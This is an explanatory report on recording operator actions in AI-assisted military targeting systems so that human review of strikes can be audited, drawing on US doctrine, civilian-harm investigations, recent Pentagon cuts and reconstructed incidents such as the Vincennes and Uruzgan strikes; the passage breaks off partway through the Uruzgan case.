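# Logging operator actions in targeting systems so that human control can be audited after a strike

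## How a strike is approved and what a record of human review would show

An operator log is a time-stamped record, made by targeting software, of what each person saw and did before a military strike. Armed forces now use software to find, rank and recommend targets, and officials who defend the practice usually point out that a person still makes the final decision. When a strike kills the wrong people, investigators need to know how carefully that person reviewed the target. The reviewer may have studied it for twenty minutes and made an honest mistake, or may have pressed "approve" without really looking. The order and the strike would be the same in both cases, so only a record of the review can show which happened.

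Units already keep a strike log, a written entry that somebody in the unit usually types during or after the strike. With an operator log, the software records people's actions as they work, whether or not anyone thinks them worth noting.

The US military publishes its procedure for choosing and attacking targets, so it is a good example to follow step by step. The steps come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual for operations in which several services fight under one commander.

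### A planned strike

Suppose analysts think a warehouse holds enemy ammunition. Someone on the intelligence staff, or in one of the air, land or sea commands, proposes it as a target. This nomination then waits for review. Analysts open an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages with the intelligence, planning and legal information about the warehouse, and work out the exact points a weapon should hit.

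If the commander fears that the analysts have misidentified the building, or that civilians also use it, the commander can ask the national intelligence agencies for a second opinion, which is called vetting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat vetting as optional because the agencies could not handle every target. The commander does not have to follow the agencies' answer. Next, a board validates the target by deciding whether it fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when troops may use force). Staff also maintain a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

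Weapons specialists then choose a munition and calculate how many are needed. Trained and certified staff estimate the likely harm to civilians and their property. That estimate informs the decision, but the manual rules out deciding by numbers alone, and targets that raise enough concern go up to the defense secretary or the president. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises along the way and reviews the choice of targets but does not make the decision. *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, from the Washington watchdog group POGO, explains that the commander who validates a target is responsible for its legality.

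After a staff briefing on the whole plan, the commander approves, rejects or modifies a ranked list of targets. The commander can also delegate this job. The approval authority, meaning the commander with the power to order or permit the strike, may therefore have seen the warehouse only as one line in a summary while other people examined it. Large staffs have to work this way, but a record showing only that a commander approved the strike leaves out who examined the warehouse and how carefully.

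Orders then go to a unit, whose crew plan the mission. Before the crew release the weapon, they and their headquarters should confirm that the target is still at the location given in the target folder and still worth hitting. Afterwards, analysts carry out a damage assessment, which covers what the weapon hit, what it destroyed, what else it harmed, and whether to attack again.

### An urgent strike

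A drone crew may spot a truck carrying a rocket launcher that has no target folder and could be gone in ten minutes. For such cases, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out six quicker steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

"Find" is the detection. In "fix", staff turn more sensors on the truck to establish where and what it is, and the step should end in positive identification. An Italian comment on NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) places identification at the same point in a nearly identical sequence. During "track", someone keeps the truck in view, and if they lose it they probably have to fix it again. Most of the planned strike's checks are then compressed into "target". Operations staff check the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate civilian harm and pick a weapon, and the approval authority decides. In "engage", the order goes to the crew, who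 must receive and understand it, and efforts to tell friend from enemy continue during the attack. "Assess" is a first look at the result.

These steps can overlap. One armed aircraft with its own sensors may carry out the first five, with what the manual calls "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". For the most fleeting targets, the manual advises settling as much as possible in advance and delegating authority to whoever has the best information. Formally, as POGO points out, the same general standards of rigor apply to urgent targets as to planned ones. But much of the human judgment takes place earlier, when a commander writes the guidance, and whether that counts as control over a particular attack is disputed. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study for a Stockholm peace research institute and the Red Cross, argues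 that people's involvement at earlier stages is no substitute for control at the point of use. The study concerns autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action once someone has switched them on, but its argument extends easily to a hurried approval.

### Where the software comes in

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the order to strike to a person. The leading American one is Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, it is now used in nearly every step above. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite or drone video with a yellow box, and a person checks the label. The software then proposes aircraft or other weapons for the strike and ranks them by time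 to target, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

The Maven Smart System has spread quickly. CSIS estimated about 80,000 users in 2026, and by September a Pentagon official put the number above 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes newer software agents meant to do this, and persistent worries about who governs them.

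CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigor or judgment, but the evidence it offers is about speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people work in parallel, and staff may have developed some of those targets months before, so this average does not measure how long anyone spent reviewing a given target or how well they did it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this concern at a Washington hearing in September 2026. Outsiders cannot confirm or dismiss it without a record of individual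 reviews.

Moving to a single system could also make strikes easier to audit. If people identify the target, weigh the options and give the order in one program, that program could time-stamp each step. With eight or nine systems, investigators would have to combine the records to reconstruct what happened.

### Approving, supervising, and how both go slack

People who discuss military AI often talk about a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". In the first arrangement, the machine can strike only on a human command. In the second, the machine proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, the attack goes ahead only in the second arrangement. This matters for record-keeping because a person on the loop may make their most important decision without clicking anything.

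Neither label guarantees quality. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, points out that a person counts as in the loop whether awake or asleep at the switch. His example is C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies each target, so this formally counts as approval. But the operator has so little time that a former operator described the job as just pressing the button that authorizes the weapon, and some critics say the human is actually out of the loop.

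Boulanin and colleagues report that people are by default bad at supervising automated systems because their attention drifts. Operators watch a machine less closely when it seems more reliable, especially if they have several things to do at once. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Operators who have been idle also cannot take control of a crisis within seconds. The American Patriot air-defense system was involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003 for this reason, and the commander in charge reportedly asked how anyone could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

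People who approve software recommendations must act, so they look more engaged than a supervisor, but after many sound recommendations approving can become a habit. They may then give nominal approval, which is approval without real examination of the target. Boulanin and colleagues leave open the ethical question of whether, and under what circumstances, approving or vetoing a machine's proposal is enough engagement in a decision to use force.

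Roff and Moyes (2016) set a stricter standard in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats. They start from the premise that a person who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. They argue that control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the tool and the setting; timely human action, with a chance to intervene; and accountability. They also hold that the law requires human judgment of each attack at the tactical level, so a general's broad orders are not enough. By this standard, the commander's signature on a list in the planned strike above would be insufficient unless someone nearer the attack also judged the warehouse.

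Others define meaningful human control differently, and states have not agreed on a definition. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group of academics, wants operators to think actively, have enough time to deliberate and be able to call off the attack quickly. DiNapoli thinks requiring a quick way to call off the attack is too strict, given the defensive weapons that many states already use, and asks only that a person can understand and shape what the system does. The US government has repeatedly rejected proposals based on the phrase "meaningful human control". These definitions all concern what the person knew and understood, and none can be checked after a strike unless someone kept a record.

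### Four questions for any record

A record of human review could show how long the review lasted, what was on the display, what people overrode, and who approved what. Each of these could settle a different kind of dispute, and each has a weakness.

The length of a review helps show whether the reviewer really examined the nomination. The relevant measure is time on task, the time a reviewer spent actively examining one nomination, rather than how long a drone had been watching the target. If a nomination came with three minutes of video and was approved eleven seconds after the file was opened, the reviewer did not watch the whole video during that review, whatever anyone remembers. A long review is much weaker evidence that the reviewer did examine the material, because a file could be open for twenty minutes while the reviewer studied it carefully or was away from the screen.

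A record of what the approval screen displayed helps investigators tell whether the reviewer missed a warning or never got one. Suppose the target folder held a note about a school next door, but the screen showed only a summary line that left it out. An investigator who had only the folder would blame the reviewer, while one who could reconstruct the screen might look instead at whoever designed the summary. Neither could tell from these records alone whether the reviewer had read what was on the screen.

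Overrides are all the human acts that depart from a recommendation: rejecting a nomination, editing it, sending it back, aborting, or a senior overruling a junior. A record of them could establish whether anyone objected and what happened to the objection. POGO wanted Congress to ask the Pentagon whether anyone had recommended cancelling any of the US strikes on boats in the Caribbean that began in September 2025, who it was, and why nobody followed the advice. Overrides can also suggest whether reviewers ever disagree with the machine, but this evidence needs careful interpretation. A reviewer who rejects nothing may not be paying attention or may have an excellent system. Boulanin and colleagues also warn of the opposite fault, under-trust, in which people override good recommendations without justification.

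An urgent strike may be approved under delegated authority and a planned one as part of a list, so both who approved a strike and what they approved can be hard to establish. A good record would tie each name to the exact version that person approved, including the building, coordinates, weapon and estimate of civilian harm, so that an auditor could tell whether somebody edited it later. It should also cover people who could have stepped in and did not, since Roff and Moyes want those who fail to act to be identifiable.

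The existing documents that POGO told Congress to demand include the commander's guidance, the operation orders, the intelligence products and the whole series of target lists. These could show when a boat became a target and on what stated grounds. They would do little to answer the first two questions, because a list does not record how long anyone looked at it or on what screen.

### Log, audit and inquiry

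People often confuse the log, the audit of it, and the inquiry that assigns responsibility. The log records events and times without judging them, and a military could keep a perfect one that nobody ever opened. In an audit, people check logs against a standard, for example to find approvals that came faster than anyone could have read the file. They can do this for one bad strike or for ten thousand uneventful ones, and they report findings such as "approved in nine seconds, no video opened". Whether that was negligent is a question for the inquiry, because the reviewer may have studied the same target that morning or been under orders to clear a queue.

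An investigation is a formal inquiry with the power to take statements and collect records, and the law of war obliges a state to open one in some cases. Roff and Moyes describe accountability as a process, after the event, of locating responsibility with particular people. Without a log of operator actions, an inquiry has to rely on memory and the strike log. Logging those actions leads to consequences only if an inquiry follows.

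A naval accident that DiNapoli recounts shows that a record of operators' actions may not explain their errors. In August 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Control of the steering had shifted by accident from one station to another, and the crew became confused. The ship's steering log showed which station had control in the crucial minutes. The Navy's investigation blamed the crew's complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedure, and the Navy later charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency, then found that the design of the new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. A record of who pressed what would have been consistent with the Navy's account, but finding the design problem required examining the screens.

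## What militaries record and investigate after a strike

The collision of the John S. McCain led to two inquiries, and investigators could walk through the ship and question its crew. A strike that may have killed civilians in hostile territory usually receives far less investigation. Whether anyone opens a file on the strike, and what it contains, depends on the law of war and each military's own rules. In the United States, it now also depends on whether enough staff remain to apply them.

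### The duty to investigate

Soldiers must not target civilians, but the law accepts some unintended civilian deaths if they are not excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. A civilian death therefore does not by itself create a duty to investigate. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, explain that a state must investigate when it learns of a possible violation. If it finds enough evidence, it must prosecute the people responsible or hand them over to another state for trial.

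Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires commanders to report breaches by their subordinates and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. However, its own regulations require units to report credible information about possible violations up the chain of command.

Whether a strike was unlawful often depends on what the approver knew and how carefully they checked. A military that keeps no record of the review cannot easily tell whether the approver ignored a warning or never received it, so it may see no sign of a violation and no reason to look for one.

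The gap matters more if recklessness can be a war crime. Hathaway and Khan reviewed the case law and found that several international courts, though not with complete consistency, have treated recklessness as enough for criminal intent. Recklessness here means roughly foreseeing a serious risk and accepting it. On that view, some strikes that governments call mistakes could be crimes, and evidence that a reviewer had clicked past a warning would be very important. Hathaway and Khan do not discuss AI except in a footnote, where they ask whether a state that uses AI systems in war has a legal duty to detect and fix their errors.

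How to investigate a strike is even less settled than when to investigate one. The Geneva Academy's *Guidelines on Investigating in Armed Conflict* (2019), a project with the Red Cross, start from the premise that the law of war lacks clear and detailed standards for investigations. The obligations are largely implicit, and countries differ in their terminology, what triggers an inquiry, and where they draw the line between administrative and criminal investigations. The guidelines offer good practice but do not bind states.

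Neither the Geneva Conventions nor Additional Protocol I lists the records that armed forces must keep about a decision to strike. States did agree on a list in a 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, under which armed forces should record, as far as practicable, which areas they targeted and the types and approximate number of munitions they used. These records are meant to help clearance teams find unexploded bombs, and the protocol does not cover who approved an attack or on what basis.

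### American practice: assessment first, investigation sometimes

In 2016 President Obama ordered US forces to review or investigate incidents involving civilian casualties. Congress then required the Pentagon to put a senior official in charge of civilian casualty policy, and later to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a hub for expertise and training. The main resulting policy is *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), an instruction that binds the whole Department of Defense. It distinguishes a post-strike assessment, a first check on whether civilians were harmed, from a formal investigation.

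Each regional command should have a civilian harm assessment cell, a small staff that receives reports of civilian harm, such as a news story that a bomb killed a family in a farmhouse. The cell establishes the date, time and place. Someone then carries out an initial review, which mostly means comparing the report with the military's own data to find an operation that could have caused the harm. If the reviewers find none, they may recommend dropping the matter.

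If they find one, an assessment normally follows. The assessors should consider all reasonably available information, including from aid groups, journalists and witnesses, and decide whether the strike "more likely than not" harmed civilians. They report an estimated number of dead and injured, how the harm happened, and any lessons. The commander or a delegate then approves the report or sends it back. New information can reopen the case if it could change the result. People who took part in the strike may not assess it.

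The instruction leaves the decision to open a formal investigation largely to the commander. A commander may order one to answer questions that an assessment left open, to look into misconduct, or because a case is especially complex or significant. Civilian deaths do not trigger one automatically, and an assessment that civilians probably died does not in itself indicate a violation of the law. If there are credible signs of a crime, however, assessors must stop assessing at once, preserve the evidence and notify criminal investigators.

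Commanders must ensure, "to the greatest extent practicable", that their forces report and archive relevant strike data in time for later assessments. Each command decides which data are relevant. The instruction is more specific about assessment results, for which commands must keep at least the date, place and type of operation, the units and aircraft, the casualty estimates, the lessons learned and the commander's response. They must also keep details such as the munition, a description of the target, and whether the strike was planned or urgent.

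An auditor could not learn from any of these items how long the reviewer spent on the nomination, what the approval screen displayed, or whether anyone objected. The unit's name narrows down who carried out the strike, but not who approved it. When commands send the results of investigations to the Center of Excellence, they must leave out anything about the personal accountability of specific individuals. This is fair to those people, who may have done nothing wrong, but it prevents the office best placed to compare strikes across commands from using these reports to identify an officer whose approvals repeatedly go wrong.

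Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, does not require a unit to keep a record of what an operator did during a particular attack. It governs how engineers design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and how officials authorize them. Designers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", trained operators must be able to understand the interface and see the system's status, and senior officials must review some weapons before development and again before use. Because the directive covers weapons, it also does not clearly apply to software that only recommends targets, such as Maven.

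The Pentagon has also held since February 2020 that its AI should be "traceable", but its definition is mostly about engineering rather than tracing a strike back to a person. Relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and the AI should come with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". A contractor could comply by carefully documenting training data and tests. The definition also mentions understanding "operational methods", which could be read generously to include logs of use, but it doesn't require them.

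### Israel's fact-finding mechanism

Israel, by contrast, assigns the first check to a dedicated military fact-finding team. Officers from outside the operation gather material about an incident and pass it to the Military Advocate General, the military's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The military set up the team in 2014, after the Turkel Commission recommended it in 2013. The government had appointed the commission to examine a 2010 raid in which Israeli commandos killed activists on the Mavi Marmara, a ship trying to break the blockade of Gaza. It also asked the commission whether Israel's way of handling alleged violations of the law of war met its international obligations.

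Before this, the chief lawyer had often relied on operational debriefings, in which a unit reviews its own actions. Israeli law keeps those debriefings confidential so that soldiers will speak frankly, which helps units learn but makes the debriefings nearly useless for prosecution. Designers of operator logs face a similar choice. Reviewers may change how they work if they expect a prosecutor to read the log, but a log that prosecutors can never read cannot support accountability.

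Human rights advocates in Israel also argued in 2010 that an inquiry should examine the orders and policies of senior officers as well as the conduct of soldiers in the field. Operator logs are a weak record of such orders and policies. A log could show that a reviewer approved forty targets in an hour but omit the instruction to clear the queue by noon if it came by telephone.

### What the files contain

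The best evidence of what assessments contain in practice comes from files that Khan obtained from the US military. She requested 1,390 assessments of alleged civilian harm from the air war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. She sued in June 2018 after the military failed to provide them, and received more than 1,300 over the next three years. These covered September 2014 to January 2018. The military had judged the allegation credible in just over 200 cases and not credible in about 1,100. *The New York Times* published most of these records in December 2021 as *The Civilian Casualty Files*.

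For the newspaper's investigation, Khan compared the files with evidence on the ground. Her reporting covered the sites of 60 incidents that the military had deemed credible and about three dozen others that it had rejected or not yet assessed. Where she could find the exact point of impact and surviving witnesses, she examined the wreckage and checked deaths against certificates, identity papers and hospital records. For their later article, Hathaway and Khan worked with a team of research assistants, mainly reading the credible files closely for patterns. They also compared some of the files with public sources such as the records of Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties.

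A typical file summarizes the allegation, lists the strikes near the alleged location on that date, and describes any that might match. It often draws on the intelligence behind the strike, the estimate of civilian casualties, and video. It may also draw on chat logs, in which the people carrying out the strike recorded their steps. These chat logs are the closest thing in the files to an operator log, but they contain only what people chose to type, so a reviewer who watched the video without commenting would leave no entry.

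Hathaway and Khan report that only about 25 of the credible incidents, just under 12 percent, triggered a full investigation. Only a quarter of the credible files included any further review, recommendation or lesson. None resulted in disciplinary action, and only one identified a potential breach of the rules of engagement. Among more than 1,300 cases, they found one in which military officials visited the site and another in which officials interviewed survivors or eyewitnesses.

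At the sites that the *Times* visited, civilian casualties were nearly double what the military had acknowledged. The military attributed 4 percent of credible cases to misidentification, meaning that its personnel had mistaken civilians for fighters. The *Times* found misidentification in 17 percent of the incidents it visited, and those cases accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The visited sites may not be typical of the whole set, so the 17 percent may not hold for all the files. Still, a careful review should catch misidentification, and the assessors seem to have often missed it.

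Many of the problems with these investigations came from relying on video. Crews film a strike to see whether it damaged the enemy, and the footage often lasts only seconds or minutes. It cannot show people under a collapsed roof, and it could end before rescuers arrived, since they often stayed away at first for fear of a second bomb. When Airwars reported civilian deaths at a firehouse and a bakery in Tabqa, Syria, in March 2017, the military said it had reviewed the strike video and found insufficient evidence of harm. According to the file on the case, no video of the firehouse strike existed. The bakery footage ran for two minutes, and heat and smoke blocked the view.

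Sometimes there was no footage to review because the aircraft's equipment had failed, no aircraft had filmed the strike, or the unit had not preserved the footage as the rules required, or could not or would not find it. After allegations that a strike in al-Bab, Syria, had killed 12 civilians in February 2017, an officer found three strikes in the area but no chat logs or video for any of them, and recommended closing the case. The public announcement cited only "insufficient information", without explaining that the missing information was the military's own.

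The 2023 instruction solves part of this problem by letting assessors conclude without imagery that civilians probably died, but footage that nobody kept is still unavailable. If cases are closed when records are missing, units have little incentive to search thoroughly for their footage. A rule that treated a missing record as a reason to investigate further would give them more incentive to find it.

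Hathaway and Khan also list incomplete or inaccurate strike logs among the recurring failures. An assessor first looks for a strike that matches the allegation. If someone typed the wrong coordinates or never made an entry, the assessor may conclude that no strike took place and stop there. The 2023 instruction requires assessment cells to search sufficiently wide areas and periods of time, which should catch a small error but not a missing entry. Software that recorded the time and coordinates automatically would remove much of this problem. This is probably the least controversial argument for operator logs, because it does not require anyone to monitor how reviewers think.

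Some files record the human actions an auditor would want to see. Before a strike in March 2016, surveillance video showed ten children playing near the target, and the staff classified them as passing through. One participant in the validation meeting objected because she believed, based on local custom, that they lived there. The file includes her objection and the later finding that the coalition had fully complied with the law.

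In a March 2017 case, planners spotted three children on the roof of a house where they believed Islamic State fighters slept, and sent the target back for further evaluation. The next day's paperwork included the children but reclassified the house as a weapons factory, a more valuable target that a commander could strike without higher approval. Because both descriptions survived, an investigator can see the change and ask what prompted it. The change does not prove bad faith, since new intelligence could have arrived overnight.

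The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, summarizes its own milder findings from 2021 about Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. Inspectors found that the command had followed its procedures for selecting and striking targets, but that its casualty paperwork was inconsistent and might contain errors and omissions. Without complete and timely paperwork, the command could not show that its units were following policy. These findings conflict with Khan's less than they may seem to, because forms can show that a target passed through every required step without showing how closely anyone examined it.

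Formal investigations have had gaps as well. A 2020 study of 228 US military investigations into civilian harm, by Columbia Law School's human rights clinic and the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), found that investigators seldom visited the site or interviewed civilian witnesses. RAND's independent 2022 assessment, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, suggests that this was partly because some in the Pentagon regarded accounting for harm after a strike as secondary to preventing it beforehand. RAND considered this a mistake, because assessments let the military learn from its operations.

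### Strikes without a file

All these studies start from files that usually exist only because somebody reported harm. Airwars submitted most of the allegations behind Khan's records. A strike would be much less likely to appear if it hit a village with no phone signal, or if the survivors did not want to attract attention. The military did not routinely look for civilian harm itself, because it gave no one the job of checking for it after every strike. Hathaway and Khan also expect their own count of mistakes to be too low because it covers only cases in which the military accepted that civilians had probably died. Reporting on the ground has often found civilian deaths in cases that the military rejected.

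Researchers also cannot calculate from these files how often strikes go wrong, because the files leave out strikes that nobody complained about. Khan and the journalist Anand Gopal avoided this problem in a 2017 investigation by visiting nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq, whether or not the military had a complaint on record. About one strike in five had killed civilians, a rate more than 30 times what the coalition acknowledged.

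Another limit of file studies is that a form stating that an officer validated a target reads the same whether the officer took an hour or ten seconds. The lack of disciplinary action in the credible cases could mean that the reviewers were careful and unlucky, or that the files contained nothing that could have exposed a careless one. More studies of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

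Even if the files did include review times, they would mainly cover strikes that went wrong or that somebody said went wrong. Finding that half of these had reviews shorter than a minute would not show that short reviews lead to errors, because half of all successful strikes might have had equally short reviews. Checking this would require a log of ordinary strikes.

### The 2022 reforms and the cuts

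The Pentagon accepted much of this criticism. In August 2022 it published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which set 11 objectives and 133 actions to be completed by the end of September 2025. Congress's audit office found that the plan covered 61 of the 68 recommendations in nine earlier studies. According to ProPublica, the idea was to embed specialists in preventing civilian harm within targeting teams. By October 2024 the department had filled nearly all of 166 new positions, according to CIVIC (2024).

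On 13 May 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General published its evaluation of the plan. Inspectors judged that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four, although their appendix lists six as mostly completed and five as partly completed. By the end of September 2025 the department had fully completed none of the eleven objectives, and all were "at risk".

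Some of the gaps predate the cuts. The plan called for minimum standards for civilian harm assessments, such as a standard list of questions to ask and sources to consult, but the Joint Staff issued guidance without them. As a result, nobody is required to ask how long a reviewer examined a target, even when the data exist.

The Joint Staff also did not set common levels of certainty for positive identification. It replied that the plan had asked it only to standardize vocabulary. Whatever the plan required, an auditor needs a fixed standard to judge an approval against. If one command requires "high confidence" and another accepts less, identical logs could show a breach in the first command and good practice in the second.

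The plan's main tool for records was a shared data platform where every command would store its assessments in the same format. Inspectors describe the platform as on track for first use in October 2025, but they also report that user testing had found it unusable, with significant problems in its data management and interfaces. It might therefore have been late even with full funding. The Army then stopped paying for it. The inspectors thought this left the Center of Excellence without the tools designed for its legal duties, since the platform was meant to serve three of the center's nine statutory purposes.

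In February 2025 the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the Center of Excellence. The Army's version would also have scrapped the action plan and the 2023 instruction. By April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision, but commands had already stopped much of the work. One official told inspectors that their command did not want to spend resources on a program that might change significantly. Current and former staff told ProPublica that the department was abandoning the mission because it did not fit Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality".

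The center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), which draws on the center's unreleased annual report. Central Command's civilian harm team shrank from ten people to one. Defense officials told the outlet that the center's remaining staff may not investigate major incidents, including the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Hegseth has also fired the military's top lawyers, as The Intercept (2026) noted in August.

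The Pentagon disputes that it is breaking the law. Elbridge Colby, its head of policy, told the inspectors that the department had appointed the senior official the law requires and that the center still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The inspectors answered that the law requires the official to oversee an actual policy, with uniform processes for recording data and investigating allegations, and they left both of their recommendations open. Colby expected a review of the policy to finish by the end of 2026.

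The center's former chief of harm assessments called the inspectors' report a "whitewash" that played down the damage, The Intercept (2026) reported. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes concerns about the office's political independence after the sudden dismissal of the previous inspector general, but says many of the findings agree with CIVIC's research from before the cuts. Policy officials refused to let the inspectors observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the plan's progress. The inspectors could still examine documents and interview staff. The Pentagon has not contested the loss of funding and personnel.

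The war with Iran has shown the effects of these losses. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, knew of one active civilian casualty investigation after US forces had used 13,629 munitions. He also said the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. A single strike can use several munitions, and some assessments may have been at an early stage. But two months later Central Command told The Intercept that it had no updates, while Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, had no way to receive Airwars' evidence of casualties from the January 2026 attack on Venezuela, and the Pentagon redirected the group to the center with nine staff.

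Software may take over some of the work. The center has built a prototype AI assistant that helps staff analyze data about civilians in an area of operations. In an Army exercise, it cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent, but the published account doesn't compare the quality of the assessments. A defense official praised a related tool, developed through Maven, as a better layer of protection for civilians. If officers come to approve these assessments with little checking, investigators will need to know how the officers reviewed both the assessment and the target.

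The next official review of approvals is an evaluation of Southern Command's targeting cycle, which the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) announced on 11 May 2026. Southern Command oversees the boat strikes, and POGO urged Congress to ask whether anyone had advised cancelling them. Inspectors will have to look for the answer in the records the command made at the time.

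## Six strikes reconstructed from recordings, logs and testimony

Most strikes leave only a form and perhaps a short video clip. A few have drawn enough attention for investigators to collect computer tapes, radio transcripts, chat messages or drone video and compare them with what people said afterwards. None of the six cases below had a full operator log, but a fragment of one, or its absence, was central to each.

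### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian Airbus bound for Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

The ship's Aegis system tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, magnetic tape equipment on the system's radar, command and weapons-control computers stored the signals that each one received and processed, so investigators could check what the crew did and when. The Los Angeles Times article *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster* reported that some of the ship's 21 recording tracks went to a Navy laboratory in Virginia to help a team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstruct the minutes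 before the launch.

The Pentagon's first account did not match the tapes. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said the plane was outside its normal air corridor and diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and more than 500 miles an hour. Fogarty placed it inside the corridor and climbing, at 10,000 feet and 400 to 475 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

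The crew's mistake came partly from a misattributed transponder signal. Aircraft transponders answer radar with a type of code called Mode II for military planes and Mode III for civilian planes. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that an operator picked up a Mode II signal from a plane still on the ground at Bandar Abbas airport and attributed it to the airliner that had just taken off. The ship's anti-air warfare coordinator accepted this because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both codes. He had a sailor check the published flight schedule, but the sailor didn't find the flight because the room was dark, the two airports were in different time zones and the flight was late.

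The altitude reports are harder to explain. Crew members remembered the plane descending towards them, and a petty officer had called out falling altitudes in the last minutes. The tapes showed a steady climb from take-off, and data and testimony from the Sides, a US frigate nearby, supported this. Fogarty's team, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), attributed the difference to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that they faced an F-14 unconsciously distorted what they read to fit that belief. Analysts later suggested that the system had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft that really was descending. Someone who typed the old number would have read out that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

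These explanations call for different remedies, and choosing between them would require a record of which track each operator had selected and what numbers the console then displayed. The ship's large screens did not show altitude beside an aircraft's symbol, so crew members had to read it from a small numerical display and work out whether the aircraft was climbing. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the devices that displayed critical information about approaching targets, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

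Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about seven minutes after the airliner took off. One officer had warned him that it might be a commercial flight, and he acknowledged the warning. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe said Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the plane was harmless. Investigators faulted an officer for passing information to the captain without checking it properly, but nobody faced discipline. Several sincere witnesses agreed on a dive that never took place, and Crowe's first announcement suggests that their account would have stood without the tapes.

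### Three vehicles in Uruzgan, 2010

The Vincennes tapes held data about an aircraft. The main evidence from Uruzgan, in southern Afghanistan, is a transcript of people talking.

On 21 February 2010 a US special forces team and Afghan soldiers were tracking insurgents when a Predator drone crew, working from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, spotted three vehicles about seven miles away. The Americans concluded that the convoy was a Taliban force trying to outflank the team. The ground commander ordered an airstrike, and helicopters fired missiles at the vehicles, which were carrying civilians. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reported up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

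Recordings of the crew's conversations and radio traffic have let researchers follow the night almost minute by minute. *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), part of an essay on the geographer Derek Gregory's blog, Geographical Imaginations, begins at 2:45 a.m., when three helicopters took off from a remote base. *Under Afghan Skies (3)* continues from shortly before dawn. At 5:31 the commander of a gunship also overhead warned that he was at the limit of his fuel and could stay five more minutes at most without a mission to fire. A log of approvals would not show this time pressure, because nobody approved or rejected anything at 5:31.

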